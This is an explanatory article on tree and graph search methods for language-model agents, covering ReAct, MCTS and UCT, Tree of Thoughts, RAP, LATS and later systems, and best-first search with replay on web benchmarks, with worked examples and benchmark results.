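# Tree and graph search for language-model agents, and the cost of exploring long tasks

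## What does it mean for a language-model agent to search?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The actions may be web searches, clicks on a page, lines of code or calls to other software. The agent usually takes one action at a time and never revisits a choice. In tree search, the program tries several actions from the same point, scores the outcome of each, and continues from the most promising point, which may be one it left earlier.

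Computer scientists developed these search techniques from the 1950s onwards for planning, finding shortest paths and playing board games, and researchers have been adapting them to language-model agents since 2023. Exploring more options takes more model calls, money and time, and whether the results justify this depends heavily on the task.

### The agent loop

The standard form of the loop comes from ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B model with a few worked examples that alternate written thoughts with actions. A thought is free text that changes nothing outside the model. An action is a command to the environment, such as a search, and an observation is the text that comes back. At step t, the agent has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t) of all observations and actions so far, and it draws its next action from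 a policy π(a_t | c_t). ReAct adds all of language to the set of permitted actions, so writing a thought also counts as an action.

One of the test environments was WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. Suppose the shopper also wants the agent to find two nightstands that qualify and buy the cheaper one. Without mistakes, this takes eight actions: the agent searches, opens one product, goes back, opens another, goes back, reopens the cheaper one, selects the finish and buys it.

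Suppose the first query is slightly off, and the results are mostly wooden tables with nickel-coloured handles. The agent opens the top two, compares their prices correctly and buys the cheaper one. Every step after the first is sensible given the steps before it, but the purchase is wrong. The back button would have helped only if the agent had noticed the mistake, and even then the misleading pages would have stayed in its context and influenced each later choice.

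Yao and colleagues saw this happen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They labelled a sample of failed runs by hand and traced 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. They suspected that these loops were partly due to greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next word, and suggested that a method that keeps several candidates might work better. On WebShop, the agent met every requirement in 40.0% of its purchases, compared with 30.1% for the same model without thoughts and 59.6% for expert human shoppers. The experts looked at more products and reworded their queries more often, which is roughly what a search procedure makes an agent do.

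Those are 2022 figures from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and the explanation for them is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in a household text game to prompt examples that closely resemble the task, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This criticism applies to the prompt, not to the loop of one action and one result at a time, which tree search extends.

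### States, nodes and branches

A state is the situation after a sequence of actions, including what the agent has seen so far. The results page before the agent has opened any product is therefore a different state from the same page after it has read two prices. A node is one state stored in the search tree. In LATS, a system that adapts Monte Carlo Tree Search to agents, each node stores the original request, the actions taken and the observations returned (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*). Expansion means adding nodes by trying actions from an existing one, and a trajectory is a complete sequence from the start to an end point.

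The size of the search problem depends on two numbers, the horizon and the branching factor. The horizon is the number of actions the task needs from start to finish, which is eight in the nightstand example. The branching factor is the number of alternative actions tried from one node. In a board game, the rules determine it. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put it at about 35 for chess and 180 for Go. In the shop, the search box accepts any text, so the number of possible actions is unlimited and the agent's designer has to choose the branching factor. Zhou and colleagues sample a fixed number of candidate actions from the model at each node.

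An evaluator, also called a value function, critic or discriminator in different papers, must then score the nodes. It might be a language model asked to rate from 0 to 1 how likely a half-finished shopping trip is to end in the right purchase, a separately trained network, or code that checks the item's price and finish.

In a tree, every node except the first has exactly one parent. Opening nightstand A and then B leads to one node, and opening B and then A leads to a different one, although the agent knows the same facts in both. A graph merges the two into a single node with two parents, so the program does not explore the same continuation twice. Game programmers call such meeting points transpositions. Even in games, merging makes it harder to discard nodes that are no longer needed. Once the player has made a real move, a program with a tree can discard every branch that move ruled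 out, while a program with a graph has to check which nodes might still be reached by another path. Merging is harder still for agents because their states include the history, and two histories are almost never identical word for word, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

### Four classical strategies

Search algorithms differ mainly in which node they expand next.

Breadth-first search expands every node at one depth before going deeper. Given enough time, it will find a solution with the fewest possible actions. With five candidates per node, however, the third layer of the tree holds 125 nodes, and the eighth, which contains the nightstand purchase, holds 390,625.

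Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then returns to the most recent node with an untried alternative. It needs little memory. Its weakness for agents is that it reconsiders the latest choices first, so it corrects a bad opening query last.

Best-first search always continues from the highest-scoring unexpanded node anywhere in the tree. If the two wooden tables score 0.2 and the results of a differently worded query score 0.5, the search leaves the tables and continues from the other query. Beam search limits the search by keeping only the few best nodes at each depth and permanently discarding the rest. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, suggest that a language model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning is a greedy best-first search with a scoring rule implicit in the model's weights. Using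 an explicit evaluator lets a designer inspect and replace the scoring rule.

A* search (pronounced "A star") also counts what a path has already cost. It expands the node with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching node n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. Take one node six clicks in with an estimated two to go, and another two clicks in with an estimated four to go. A search guided by h alone prefers the first. A* prefers the second, because 2 + 4 is less than 6 + 2. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, a property called admissibility, A* is guaranteed to find the cheapest solution where one exists. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, note how hard it is to design accurate estimates of this kind for open-ended reasoning. A language model's guess about the clicks remaining may be useful, but nothing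 stops it from being too high, and the guarantee then lapses.

### Monte Carlo Tree Search

Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) estimates how good a node is through repeated trials, rather than relying on a ready-made estimate, and uses the results of earlier trials to direct later ones. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for the game of Go. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* presented the selection rule that most versions still use.

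Each trial has four phases. In selection, the program starts at the root of the tree and moves down from parent to child until it reaches the edge of what it has stored. In expansion, it adds at least one new node there. In simulation, it plays on from the new node to an end point, in the classical version by choosing moves at random, and notes the result; such a playthrough is called a rollout. In backpropagation, it carries the result back up the path and updates the visit count and average value of every node along the way. If r is the new result and N(s) the visit count including this trial, the updated average is

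V(s) = [V_old(s) · (N(s) − 1) + r] / N(s)

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. A user can stop it at any moment and take the best action found so far.

Selection is the delicate part. A program that always follows the child with the best average may never learn that a neglected sibling was better, since one unlucky rollout can sink a good move. A program that spreads its trials evenly wastes most of them. Kocsis and Szepesvári borrowed their answer from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of pulls between testing them and playing the best one. Their rule, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), tries each child once and after that picks the child with the highest value of

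UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

The first term favors children that have scored well so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the child and grows slowly as it visits the child's siblings. The weight w sets the balance between the two, and Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual starting point when values lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose w = 1 and the parent has had ten visits, divided among three children.

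| Child | Average value | Visits | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

The rule picks C, the child with the lowest average, because one trial is very little evidence of its value. If the new trial returns 0, C's average falls to 0.1 and its score to about 1.20, and the program visits B next. If the trial returns 1, C's average rises to 0.6 and the program visits it again. With w = 0.1, the bonuses would have been too small to affect the original choice, and the rule would have picked A. Over many trials, the tree grows deep where results have been good and stays shallow elsewhere.

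### What Go supplied and an agent lacks

For decades, the search methods that worked for chess and checkers worked poorly for Go (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012, *The grand challenge of computer Go*). MCTS took Go programs from the level of an average amateur to an advanced one. AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks trained to propose moves and judge positions, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran 1,600 simulations before every move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

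That volume of trial and error was possible because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and simulating it takes little computation. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero used the rules during search to generate the position after each sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the game engine could compute the next position exactly from the current one and a legal move. Trying a bad line of play during search took little computing time and left the real board unchanged.

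The shopping agent, by contrast, has no list of legal actions, so it has to come up with its own candidates, and search cannot find a good query that the model never proposes. It also has no simulator. To learn what a product page contains, it must load the page and run the language model on it, and it cannot undo some actions, such as buying. Finally, it has no reliable score, because a real shop confirms that an order went through, but not that the nightstand was the right one. WebShop does report how well the purchase matches the request, but only because it is a benchmark whose makers wrote down the answers.

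One response is to learn a simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observed in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that planning programs' reliance on known rules kept them out of uses such as intelligent assistants. Their program, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its own moves and matched AlphaZero's superhuman play without being told the rules. Search helped much less in Atari games than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which they tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. Search inherits the errors of the model it uses, and a model of a web store is likely to have more of them because a web store is much less regular than an Atari game.

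### Parallel sampling

Parallel sampling is a much simpler way to use extra computation. It runs several independent trajectories from the start and chooses among them at the end, by a score or by a vote. Yao and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline in 2022. They sampled 21 separate chains of reasoning for each question, without any actions, and took the majority answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 29.4% for a single chain to 33.4%.

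The method does not require storing a tree, returning to an earlier state or evaluating partial work. All the runs can happen at once, so the user waits about as long as for a single run, at least when the runs do not interfere with each other. Five agents that each buy a nightstand would interfere, so they would have to stop before the final click. The method is wasteful because every run repeats the opening steps, and what one run discovers about a dead end is not available to the others.

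Repeated attempts help less than they would if failures were independent, because the same model tends to misread the same request in the same way. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, five attempts would include at least one success 92% of the time, but correlated failures lower that figure. A success also helps only if the vote or the evaluator selects it.

Even so, tree search should be judged against parallel sampling at an equal budget. Forty actions allow five complete attempts at the nightstand task, or one tree with forty branches. Wei and colleagues report that MCTS-based methods routinely gain 10–40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist. But greedy decoding makes only one attempt, so a gain over it combines the effect of using more computation with the effect of organizing that computation as a tree. Only a comparison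 with parallel sampling can separate the two.

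## How does LATS adapt Monte Carlo Tree Search to agents, and what did it gain?

LATS built on two systems from May 2023. Tree of Thoughts ran breadth-first and depth-first search over a model's written reasoning and used the same model to score the nodes. RAP (Reasoning via Planning) used MCTS and had the model predict the result of each action. Neither system interacted with anything outside the model. LATS kept the tree and the model's scores but replaced the predicted results with real ones from a test environment.

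### Tree of Thoughts

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 solve problems in short written steps, called thoughts, and stored each partial solution as a node in a tree. Their main test was the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a player can compute 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is one thought, so the tree has three levels. At each node, GPT-4 proposes several next equations and then judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks for each judgement three times and keeps the five best nodes per level. This is beam search, because it discards all other nodes, although the paper calls it breadth-first search.

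On 100 hard puzzles, the method solved 74%. Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning once from start to finish, solved 4%, and a majority vote over 100 such chains solved 9%. About 60% of the chains had failed by the end of their first equation. When Yao and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 100 chains was right, the chain-of-thought rate rose to 49%. A tree that kept only one node per level solved 45%. Judging each step before taking the next therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement over a single chain, and keeping more than one node per level accounted for the rest.

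The gain from Tree of Thoughts depended on the model and the task. With GPT-3.5, it solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90%, but GPT-4 already handled these school mathematics problems well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that Tree of Thoughts explored about 70 nodes per Game of 24 puzzle with four model calls each, or about 280 calls for a three-step solution. Later methods use fewer tokens. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the same game with about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used.

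For 5×5 crosswords, Yao and colleagues switched to depth-first search. The program filled in the most promising word, and it pruned the branch and backed up whenever GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had become impossible. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, and completed four of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% of the words right and completed one puzzle. But pruning also discarded correct work, because GPT-4 made mistakes such as treating the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search reached the solutions of three puzzles it had missed, although it got fewer words right overall.

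### RAP

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, came closer to the kind of search that worked for Go. Their language model serves as both the agent, which proposes actions, and a world model, which predicts the state each action leads to. In Blocksworld, a planning test in which the agent must rearrange up to five blocks into a given order, an action might be to pick up the orange block. The model then describes the new arrangement, and the program stores that description as the next node. The search runs selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation on these predicted states, without taking actions in a real environment.

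In Blocksworld, the reward combines the probability that the model gives to the action with the number of goal conditions that the predicted arrangement meets. A half-finished mathematics solution has no such conditions to count, so Hao and colleagues use two other rewards. One is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is useful, and the other is the share of sampled answers that agree with each other.

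With 20 iterations of RAP's search, Meta's LLaMA-33B model solved every Blocksworld problem that needs two steps, 88% of those that need four and 42% of those that need six. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same model solved 17%, 2% and none, and the much stronger GPT-4 solved 50%, 63% and 40%. Blocksworld is a favorable case because, much as in Go, the program could list the legal moves at every node and compare each arrangement with the goal. GSM8K offers neither advantage. There, ten iterations of RAP answered 48.6% of the questions correctly, about two percentage points more than the 46.8% from a majority vote over ten independent chains. Combining the answers from all ten iterations raised RAP to 51.6%, about five points above the majority vote.

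RAP also needs a model that can predict what an action will do. A model can do this for five blocks, but it cannot predict the price on a product page it has not opened.

### The six operations of LATS

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by having the agent carry out the actions and read the results. Their method, LATS, repeats six operations: selection, expansion, evaluation, simulation, backpropagation and reflection. In one example from its prompts, the agent has to find out which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. It can search for a Wikipedia page, look up a keyword on the page, or finish with an answer.

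LATS selects nodes as classical MCTS does, with an exploration weight of 1. To expand a node, it samples n actions from the model, usually five, and carries out all of them. For example, three of the five might search for *Arthur's Magazine* and two for *First for Women*.

Evaluation gives each new node a starting value, before anyone knows how the trajectory will end:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

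LM(s) is the model's own rating. The model reads the trajectory so far, including the latest observation, then writes a short analysis and gives a score from 1 to 10. Tree of Thoughts uses a similar rating, but its model doesn't see any outside result. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which assumes that an action is more likely to be right if the model proposes it repeatedly from the same state. Zhou and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for HotpotQA and to 0.8 for WebShop and programming.

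Suppose the model rates the search for *Arthur's Magazine* at 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Three of the five samples proposed it, so its self-consistency, taken as simple agreement, is 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the starting value is

V = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.7

Simulation continues from there to an end point. LATS repeats expansion and evaluation at every step and moves to the child with the highest value, whereas classical MCTS plays random moves. Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode folds simulation into a single loop that walks from the root to a final answer, adds children at every unfinished node it reaches, and chooses among them by UCT. Because new siblings have the same visit count, they get the same exploration bonus, and UCT picks the one with the highest value.

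*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account, describes LATS differently. In its version, the model finishes each trajectory by greedy decoding, the program finally takes the root's most-visited child, and there is no reflection. This is a more conventional form of MCTS and uses less compute, because a greedy rollout needs one model call per step, while LATS samples and scores five candidates.

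Once the trajectory has ended, the environment returns a reward r, and backpropagation updates every node on the path. The pseudocode starts all visit counts at one, so the first trial through a node brings its count to two. If the agent gave the wrong answer, r is 0 and the node's value becomes

V = [0.7 · (2 − 1) + 0] / 2 = 0.35

A sibling that started at 0.5 now looks better, so the next trial goes there. A second failure at the original node would lower its value to 0.23. In WebShop, where rewards can be partial, a first purchase that met half the requirements would have left the value at 0.6. Starting the counts at one gives the model's guess the same weight as one real trial. If they started at zero, as is usual, the first result would replace the guess.

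In the reflection step, the model reads a failed trajectory and its reward, then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. In one of the programming prompts, a function called "add" subtracts its second number from its first. The model writes that the tests failed because of the minus sign and recommends a plus. The program stores the note with the failed attempt and includes both in later prompts to the agent and the evaluator. This idea comes from Reflexion, an earlier method in which the agent uses such notes when it retries the whole task from the beginning. A note can lead the model to propose a new branch, which a numerical reward can't do because it can only lower the value of branches already in the tree.

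The search stops at the first success or after k trajectories. To return the model to an earlier node, the program only has to put the text of that state back in the prompt. The environment must also return to that state, which WebShop allows but many real systems do not.

### What LATS gained

Zhou and colleagues compared LATS with ReAct and Reflexion on question answering, shopping and programming. The programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, are sets of short Python problems with automatic tests.

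| Test | Model | ReAct, one run | ReAct, best of k | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 38% (k = 50) | 51% | 63% |
| WebShop, all requirements met | GPT-3.5 | 28% | 32% (k = 30) | 35% | 38% |
| WebShop, average score out of 100 | GPT-3.5 | 53.8 | 59.1 (k = 30) | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| HumanEval, problems solved | GPT-3.5 | 56.9% | – | 68.1% | 83.8% |
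| MBPP, problems solved | GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | – | 70.0% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval, problems solved | GPT-4 | – | – | 91.0% | 92.7% |

The HotpotQA test used 100 questions, with up to 50 trajectories per question and five candidate actions sampled at each step (n = 5). Fifty such trajectories contain as many sampled actions as 250 separate runs of the same length. Zhou and colleagues also ran ReAct 250 times per question, and its best-of-k score was 42%. This is close to the equal-budget comparison needed to judge tree search, although LATS made additional calls for evaluation and reflection. LATS scored 21 points higher, which is the best evidence in the paper that searching a tree can beat repeating the task.

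A wider tree improved LATS's score, with diminishing returns. It scored 48% with one child per expansion, 58% with three, 63% with five and 65% with ten. With only one child, the agent has almost no alternatives to compare at each step, so it makes a series of attempts informed by reflections on earlier ones. Reflexion does roughly the same thing and scored a similar 51%.

Access to Wikipedia helped LATS surprisingly little, raising its score from 62% of the questions with GPT-3.5's memory alone to 63% with the search tool. Tree of Thoughts and RAP did worse with the tool (39% and 54%) than without it (55% and 60%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that tree search is harder to apply to actions than to reasoning. LATS scored highest, 71%, when it tried memory first and turned to Wikipedia only if that failed.

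On WebShop, LATS raised the average score much more than the success rate. It bought products that met more of the requirements, but usually still missed one. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for web tasks had a lower average score (67.5) but a higher success rate (45%). Human experts averaged 82.1 and succeeded 59.6% of the time. The reflections did not help much here because they were often too general.

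For programming, Zhou and colleagues changed the search so that each node is a complete program. Each action is therefore another attempt at the whole task, and there is nothing to simulate. The model first writes a few tests. The system runs each candidate program on them, uses the share of tests passed as the reward, and includes the error messages in the next prompt. With eight iterations of five candidates, it writes at most 40 programs per problem and submits the one with the highest value to the real tests. This is closer to repeated debugging with a choice of starting points than to planning a sequence of actions. LATS beat Reflexion by nearly 16 points with GPT-3.5 and by under two points with GPT-4, which solved 80.1% of the problems on its own.

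### Which parts matter

In further experiments on HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time.

| Version of LATS | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Complete | 63% |
| Without reflection | 58% |
| Maximum depth of four steps | 58% |
| Exploration weight of 0.5 | 55% |
| Depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42% |
| Without the model's rating | 37% |

The model's rating matters most. Without it, LATS still has its tree, visit counts and final rewards, but does no better than 50 independent ReAct runs, which scored 38%. Final rewards are rare, and on HotpotQA each one only shows whether an answer was right, so without the rating, the search has almost nothing to guide it within a trajectory. But *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with 61 tools, warns that LATS's value estimates can be noisy and that inconsistent scoring may limit how far ahead it can plan.

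Replacing MCTS with depth-first search lowered the score by 21 points. The depth-first version still prunes low-rated branches but does not carry results back up the tree, so a failure deep in one branch does not affect choices near the root.

The evidence for the self-consistency term is weak. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 50 Game of 24 puzzles, where LATS using GPT-3.5 solved 44% with the term and 40% without it, a difference of two puzzles. RAP also solved 40%, and Tree of Thoughts solved 20%.

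### How far the numbers can be trusted

The HotpotQA experiments used oracle feedback, which showed the agent whether its answer was correct. Since LATS stops at the first correct answer, its 63% is in effect the share of questions that at least one of up to 50 trajectories got right. In real use there is no such signal, so LATS would have to choose among its own answers. For the 71% result, the agent also relied on the oracle to determine when to switch to Wikipedia.

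Zhou and colleagues followed earlier work in this practice and gave the baselines the same feedback, so the ranking of the methods is still informative. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, nevertheless call the practice flawed and point out that LATS limits its computation by stopping early, which is impossible without access to the correct answer. WebShop has a milder form of the problem because its reward comes from the benchmark's record of what the shopper wanted. HumanEval avoids it because the search used only tests that the agent could have in practice.

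The samples are also small. With 100 questions, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about nine points. LATS's lead over 250 ReAct runs is too large for sampling error to explain, but the five-point gain from reflection may not be. On WebShop, LATS made the right purchase for 19 of 50 instructions (38%), compared with 16 (32%) for simple repetition. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, LATS solved about three more of the 164 problems than Reflexion did.

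Some scores in the LATS paper differ between tables. On HotpotQA with five children and 50 trajectories, LATS scores 63% in most tables and 61% in another. Tree of Thoughts with ReAct prompting scores 39% in the main comparison and 49% in the efficiency tables. The efficiency tables give 39% as its score with 30 trajectories, so the main comparison may have used that figure by mistake. If 49% is correct, LATS leads Tree of Thoughts by 12 to 14 points instead of 24.

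Zhou and colleagues' cost figures cover only the questions that each method answered correctly. On those questions, LATS used an average of 66.65 nodes and 173,290 tokens per question, RAP used 70.60 nodes and 176,500 tokens, and Tree of Thoughts used 84.05 nodes and 210,215 tokens. Failed searches run through all 50 trajectories, and LATS failed on more than a third of the questions. When Gan and colleagues reran LATS and included the failures, they measured 185,392 tokens per question.

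LATS scored lower in an independent test. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) ran it with GPT-4 five times on all 164 HumanEval problems. It solved 88.0% on average, and individual runs ranged from 82.3% to 91.5%, all below the published 92.7%. (*AutoDev* (2024) cites a higher figure, 94.4%, from a public leaderboard.) Each run cost $134.50 on average, about 55 times as much as a simple baseline that solved 93.2% for $2.45. The baseline retries with gradually rising temperature, which makes the model's output more varied.

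### What later systems changed

Some methods use tree search to produce training data. Agent Q (2024) combines it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to be more likely to produce the better of two outputs. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Agent Q learns from both successful and failed trajectories, so some of what it finds during search becomes part of the model. LATS instead starts every task with the same model and an empty tree.

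Gan and colleagues removed the simulation step and the oracle. In MASTER, GPT-4 carries out an action, checks the facts in the result, rates the progress, and gives a confidence score for that rating. If confidence is low, the rating counts for less and the exploration bonus grows. When a branch reaches an answer, GPT-4 itself accepts or rejects it, and a rejection lowers the values along the path. MASTER answered 76% of 100 HotpotQA questions, using 10,937 tokens per question, about 6% of what LATS used.

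The comparison with MASTER is not quite fair to LATS. On HotpotQA, MASTER was given a set of relevant and irrelevant paragraphs, whereas LATS had to search all of Wikipedia. For WebShop, Gan and colleagues list MASTER's average score, 0.80, alongside LATS's success rate, 0.38. LATS's average score was 0.76.

In its own ablations, MASTER still scored 73.3% on HotpotQA with one child per expansion instead of two, and its WebShop score fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%. With random ratings in place of GPT-4's, it scored 23.3% on HotpotQA and 15.7% on WebShop. Nearly all of its performance came from checking each step carefully rather than from comparing alternatives side by side. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of the version of Tree of Thoughts with one node per level.

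Extra branches may add so little because they are often the same branch in different words. Using *LiTS*, a software framework for tree search, Li and Tao (2026) found that when the number of possible actions is unlimited, a lack of variety in the model's proposals limits the search more than the quality of the scores does.

Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026), in *SYMPHONY*, addressed this by drawing the branches from several different models. At each expansion, a rule much like UCT chooses which model to ask. It adds the average value of the nodes that a model has produced so far to a bonus for models that have had few turns. All the models share the reflections on failed attempts. When a model rates a node, it also states a confidence C between 0 and 1, and the program reduces the rating Z accordingly:

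R = Z · (1 − E), where E = −C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C)

E is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at C = 0.5. A rating of 0.8 becomes 0.54 with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.25 with a confidence of 0.5. Oddly, a rating with a confidence of only 0.1 counts as much as the same rating with a confidence of 0.9, because both confidences give the same entropy.

Zhu and colleagues tested a small pool of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1) and a large pool of GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. On HotpotQA, again with oracle feedback, the large pool scored 79% and the small pool 59%. Their success rates on WebShop were 72% and 56%, and they solved 96.5% and 92.7% of the MBPP problems. With both limited to ten trajectories, the large pool needed 9.47 nodes per HotpotQA question, compared with 28.42 for LATS.

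The mixture of three small models did produce more varied branches. On MBPP, it gave four different candidates in more than 80% of expansions, compared with fewer than 20% for a single model. Raising the temperature or prompting one model to disagree with itself had little effect on variety.

It is harder to determine how much of the improvement over LATS comes from the mixture. Zhu and colleagues state that all their baselines ran on GPT-4, but their LATS figures are identical to those Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-3.5. The comparison therefore reflects newer models as well as a new search method.

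Some of the same researchers later ran the missing comparison in *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), giving SYMPHONY one, two or all three of the small models. On HotpotQA it scored 27% to 32% with one model, 47% to 52% with two, and 59% with three. On WebShop, the success rate rose from at most 39% with one model to 56% with three. Because the search method stayed the same and none of the three models is strong, this is good evidence that variety itself helps. Its effect on token use was inconsistent. The full pool used 18.7 million tokens on HotpotQA, fewer than two of the three models each used alone, but 139.3 million on WebShop, more than any single model used.

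GLIDE keeps the three small models but changes the evaluator. Models differ in how generously they rate their own work, so a 0.8 from one may mean less than a 0.6 from another. GLIDE instead calculates a score from a model's internal activity while the model writes a step, and compares that score with the model's recent ones. It also tries fewer actions where the score is already high. HotpotQA accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, and token use fell from 18.7 million to 10.5 million. The method needs access to a model's internal states, which companies selling closed models usually don't provide, so it cannot run on most of the strongest models.

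## What changes when the search acts in a real environment?

LATS returned to an earlier node by putting the text of that state back in the prompt. That was enough for Wikipedia questions, because reading a page changes nothing. An agent that has put two products in a shopping cart or deleted some files has changed something outside the prompt. It has to restore the cart or the files before trying another branch, or that branch will start from the wrong state.

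### Best-first search on working websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues applied search to agents that use a browser in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). They tested it on two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a map, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require the agent to understand images. Researchers host these sites on their own servers, so they can reset them.

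The method is a best-first search. It keeps a frontier, a queue of unvisited nodes ordered by score. In each iteration, the program takes the highest-scoring node from the frontier, brings the browser to that state and gets a score between 0 and 1 from the evaluator. If no earlier node scored higher, the program records this one as the best so far. It then gets possible next actions from the agent and adds the resulting states to the frontier.

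To get these actions, the program samples 20 responses from the model and keeps the five most frequent actions. The evaluator, GPT-4o, receives the task, recent screenshots, the actions taken so far and the page's address. It gives a score of 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is incomplete but on the right track, and 0 if it is failing. A single score is coarse and unreliable, so the program samples 20 and averages them. For example, two scores of 1, 12 of 0.5 and six of 0 give an average of (2 + 6) / 20 = 0.4.

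New nodes enter the queue with their parent's score, and the program evaluates each one only when its turn comes. Scoring all five new nodes immediately would mean visiting each one and returning to the parent every time. Koh and colleagues say A* loosely inspired the method, which, unlike A*, has no term for the cost of the path so far.

One VisualWebArena task asks the agent to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it reached the second product by typing a query. Suppose that the evaluator scores the state after the first addition at 0.5. Its five child nodes, including the homepage and the results of a new query, all enter the queue at 0.5. If the evaluator then scores the homepage at only 0.2, the homepage's children enter at 0.2 and wait behind its four siblings.

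Each search looks at most five actions ahead and stops when a node's score reaches a set threshold or when the program has visited c nodes, with c = 20 in the main experiments. The program then goes to the best node it has found and starts a new search there, repeating this until the agent has taken five actions in total. The best node may still score below the threshold. In one WebArena task, the search reached its node limit and the program took the best path found, which scored 0.68 and turned out to be correct.

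### Resetting and replaying

For each node in the queue, the program stores the list of actions that leads to it. To backtrack, it resets the environment to its starting state and repeats the whole list. Visiting a node four actions deep takes a reset and four actions, even if the browser was just on its parent. The browser's back button would be faster, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

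Replay also assumes that the site responds the same way every time, which Koh and colleagues' test sites mostly do. On a real site, a product may have sold out or a pop-up may have moved the button. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent for computer use, explains that even on the WebArena test sites, changes left over from earlier runs can affect the outcome of later tasks, which makes large-scale parallel testing impractical.

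Later systems shortened the replay. *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) loads the nearest saved web address on the path and repeats only the actions after it. Its agent took 12.4 minutes per successful WebArena task, compared with 20.8 for Koh and colleagues' search. Most of the time saved came from a separate feature that evaluates unvisited pages in the background while the agent works.

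*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) also made replay safer. Its agent first runs the replay in a second browser tab and compares each page with a snapshot from the first visit. If a page no longer matches, the agent abandons that branch and leaves the main tab unchanged. On a site that changes constantly, every replay may fail, and the agent must then try one action after another without a way to go back.

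### What the search gained

Search improved the success rate of both models that Koh and colleagues tested on the two full benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

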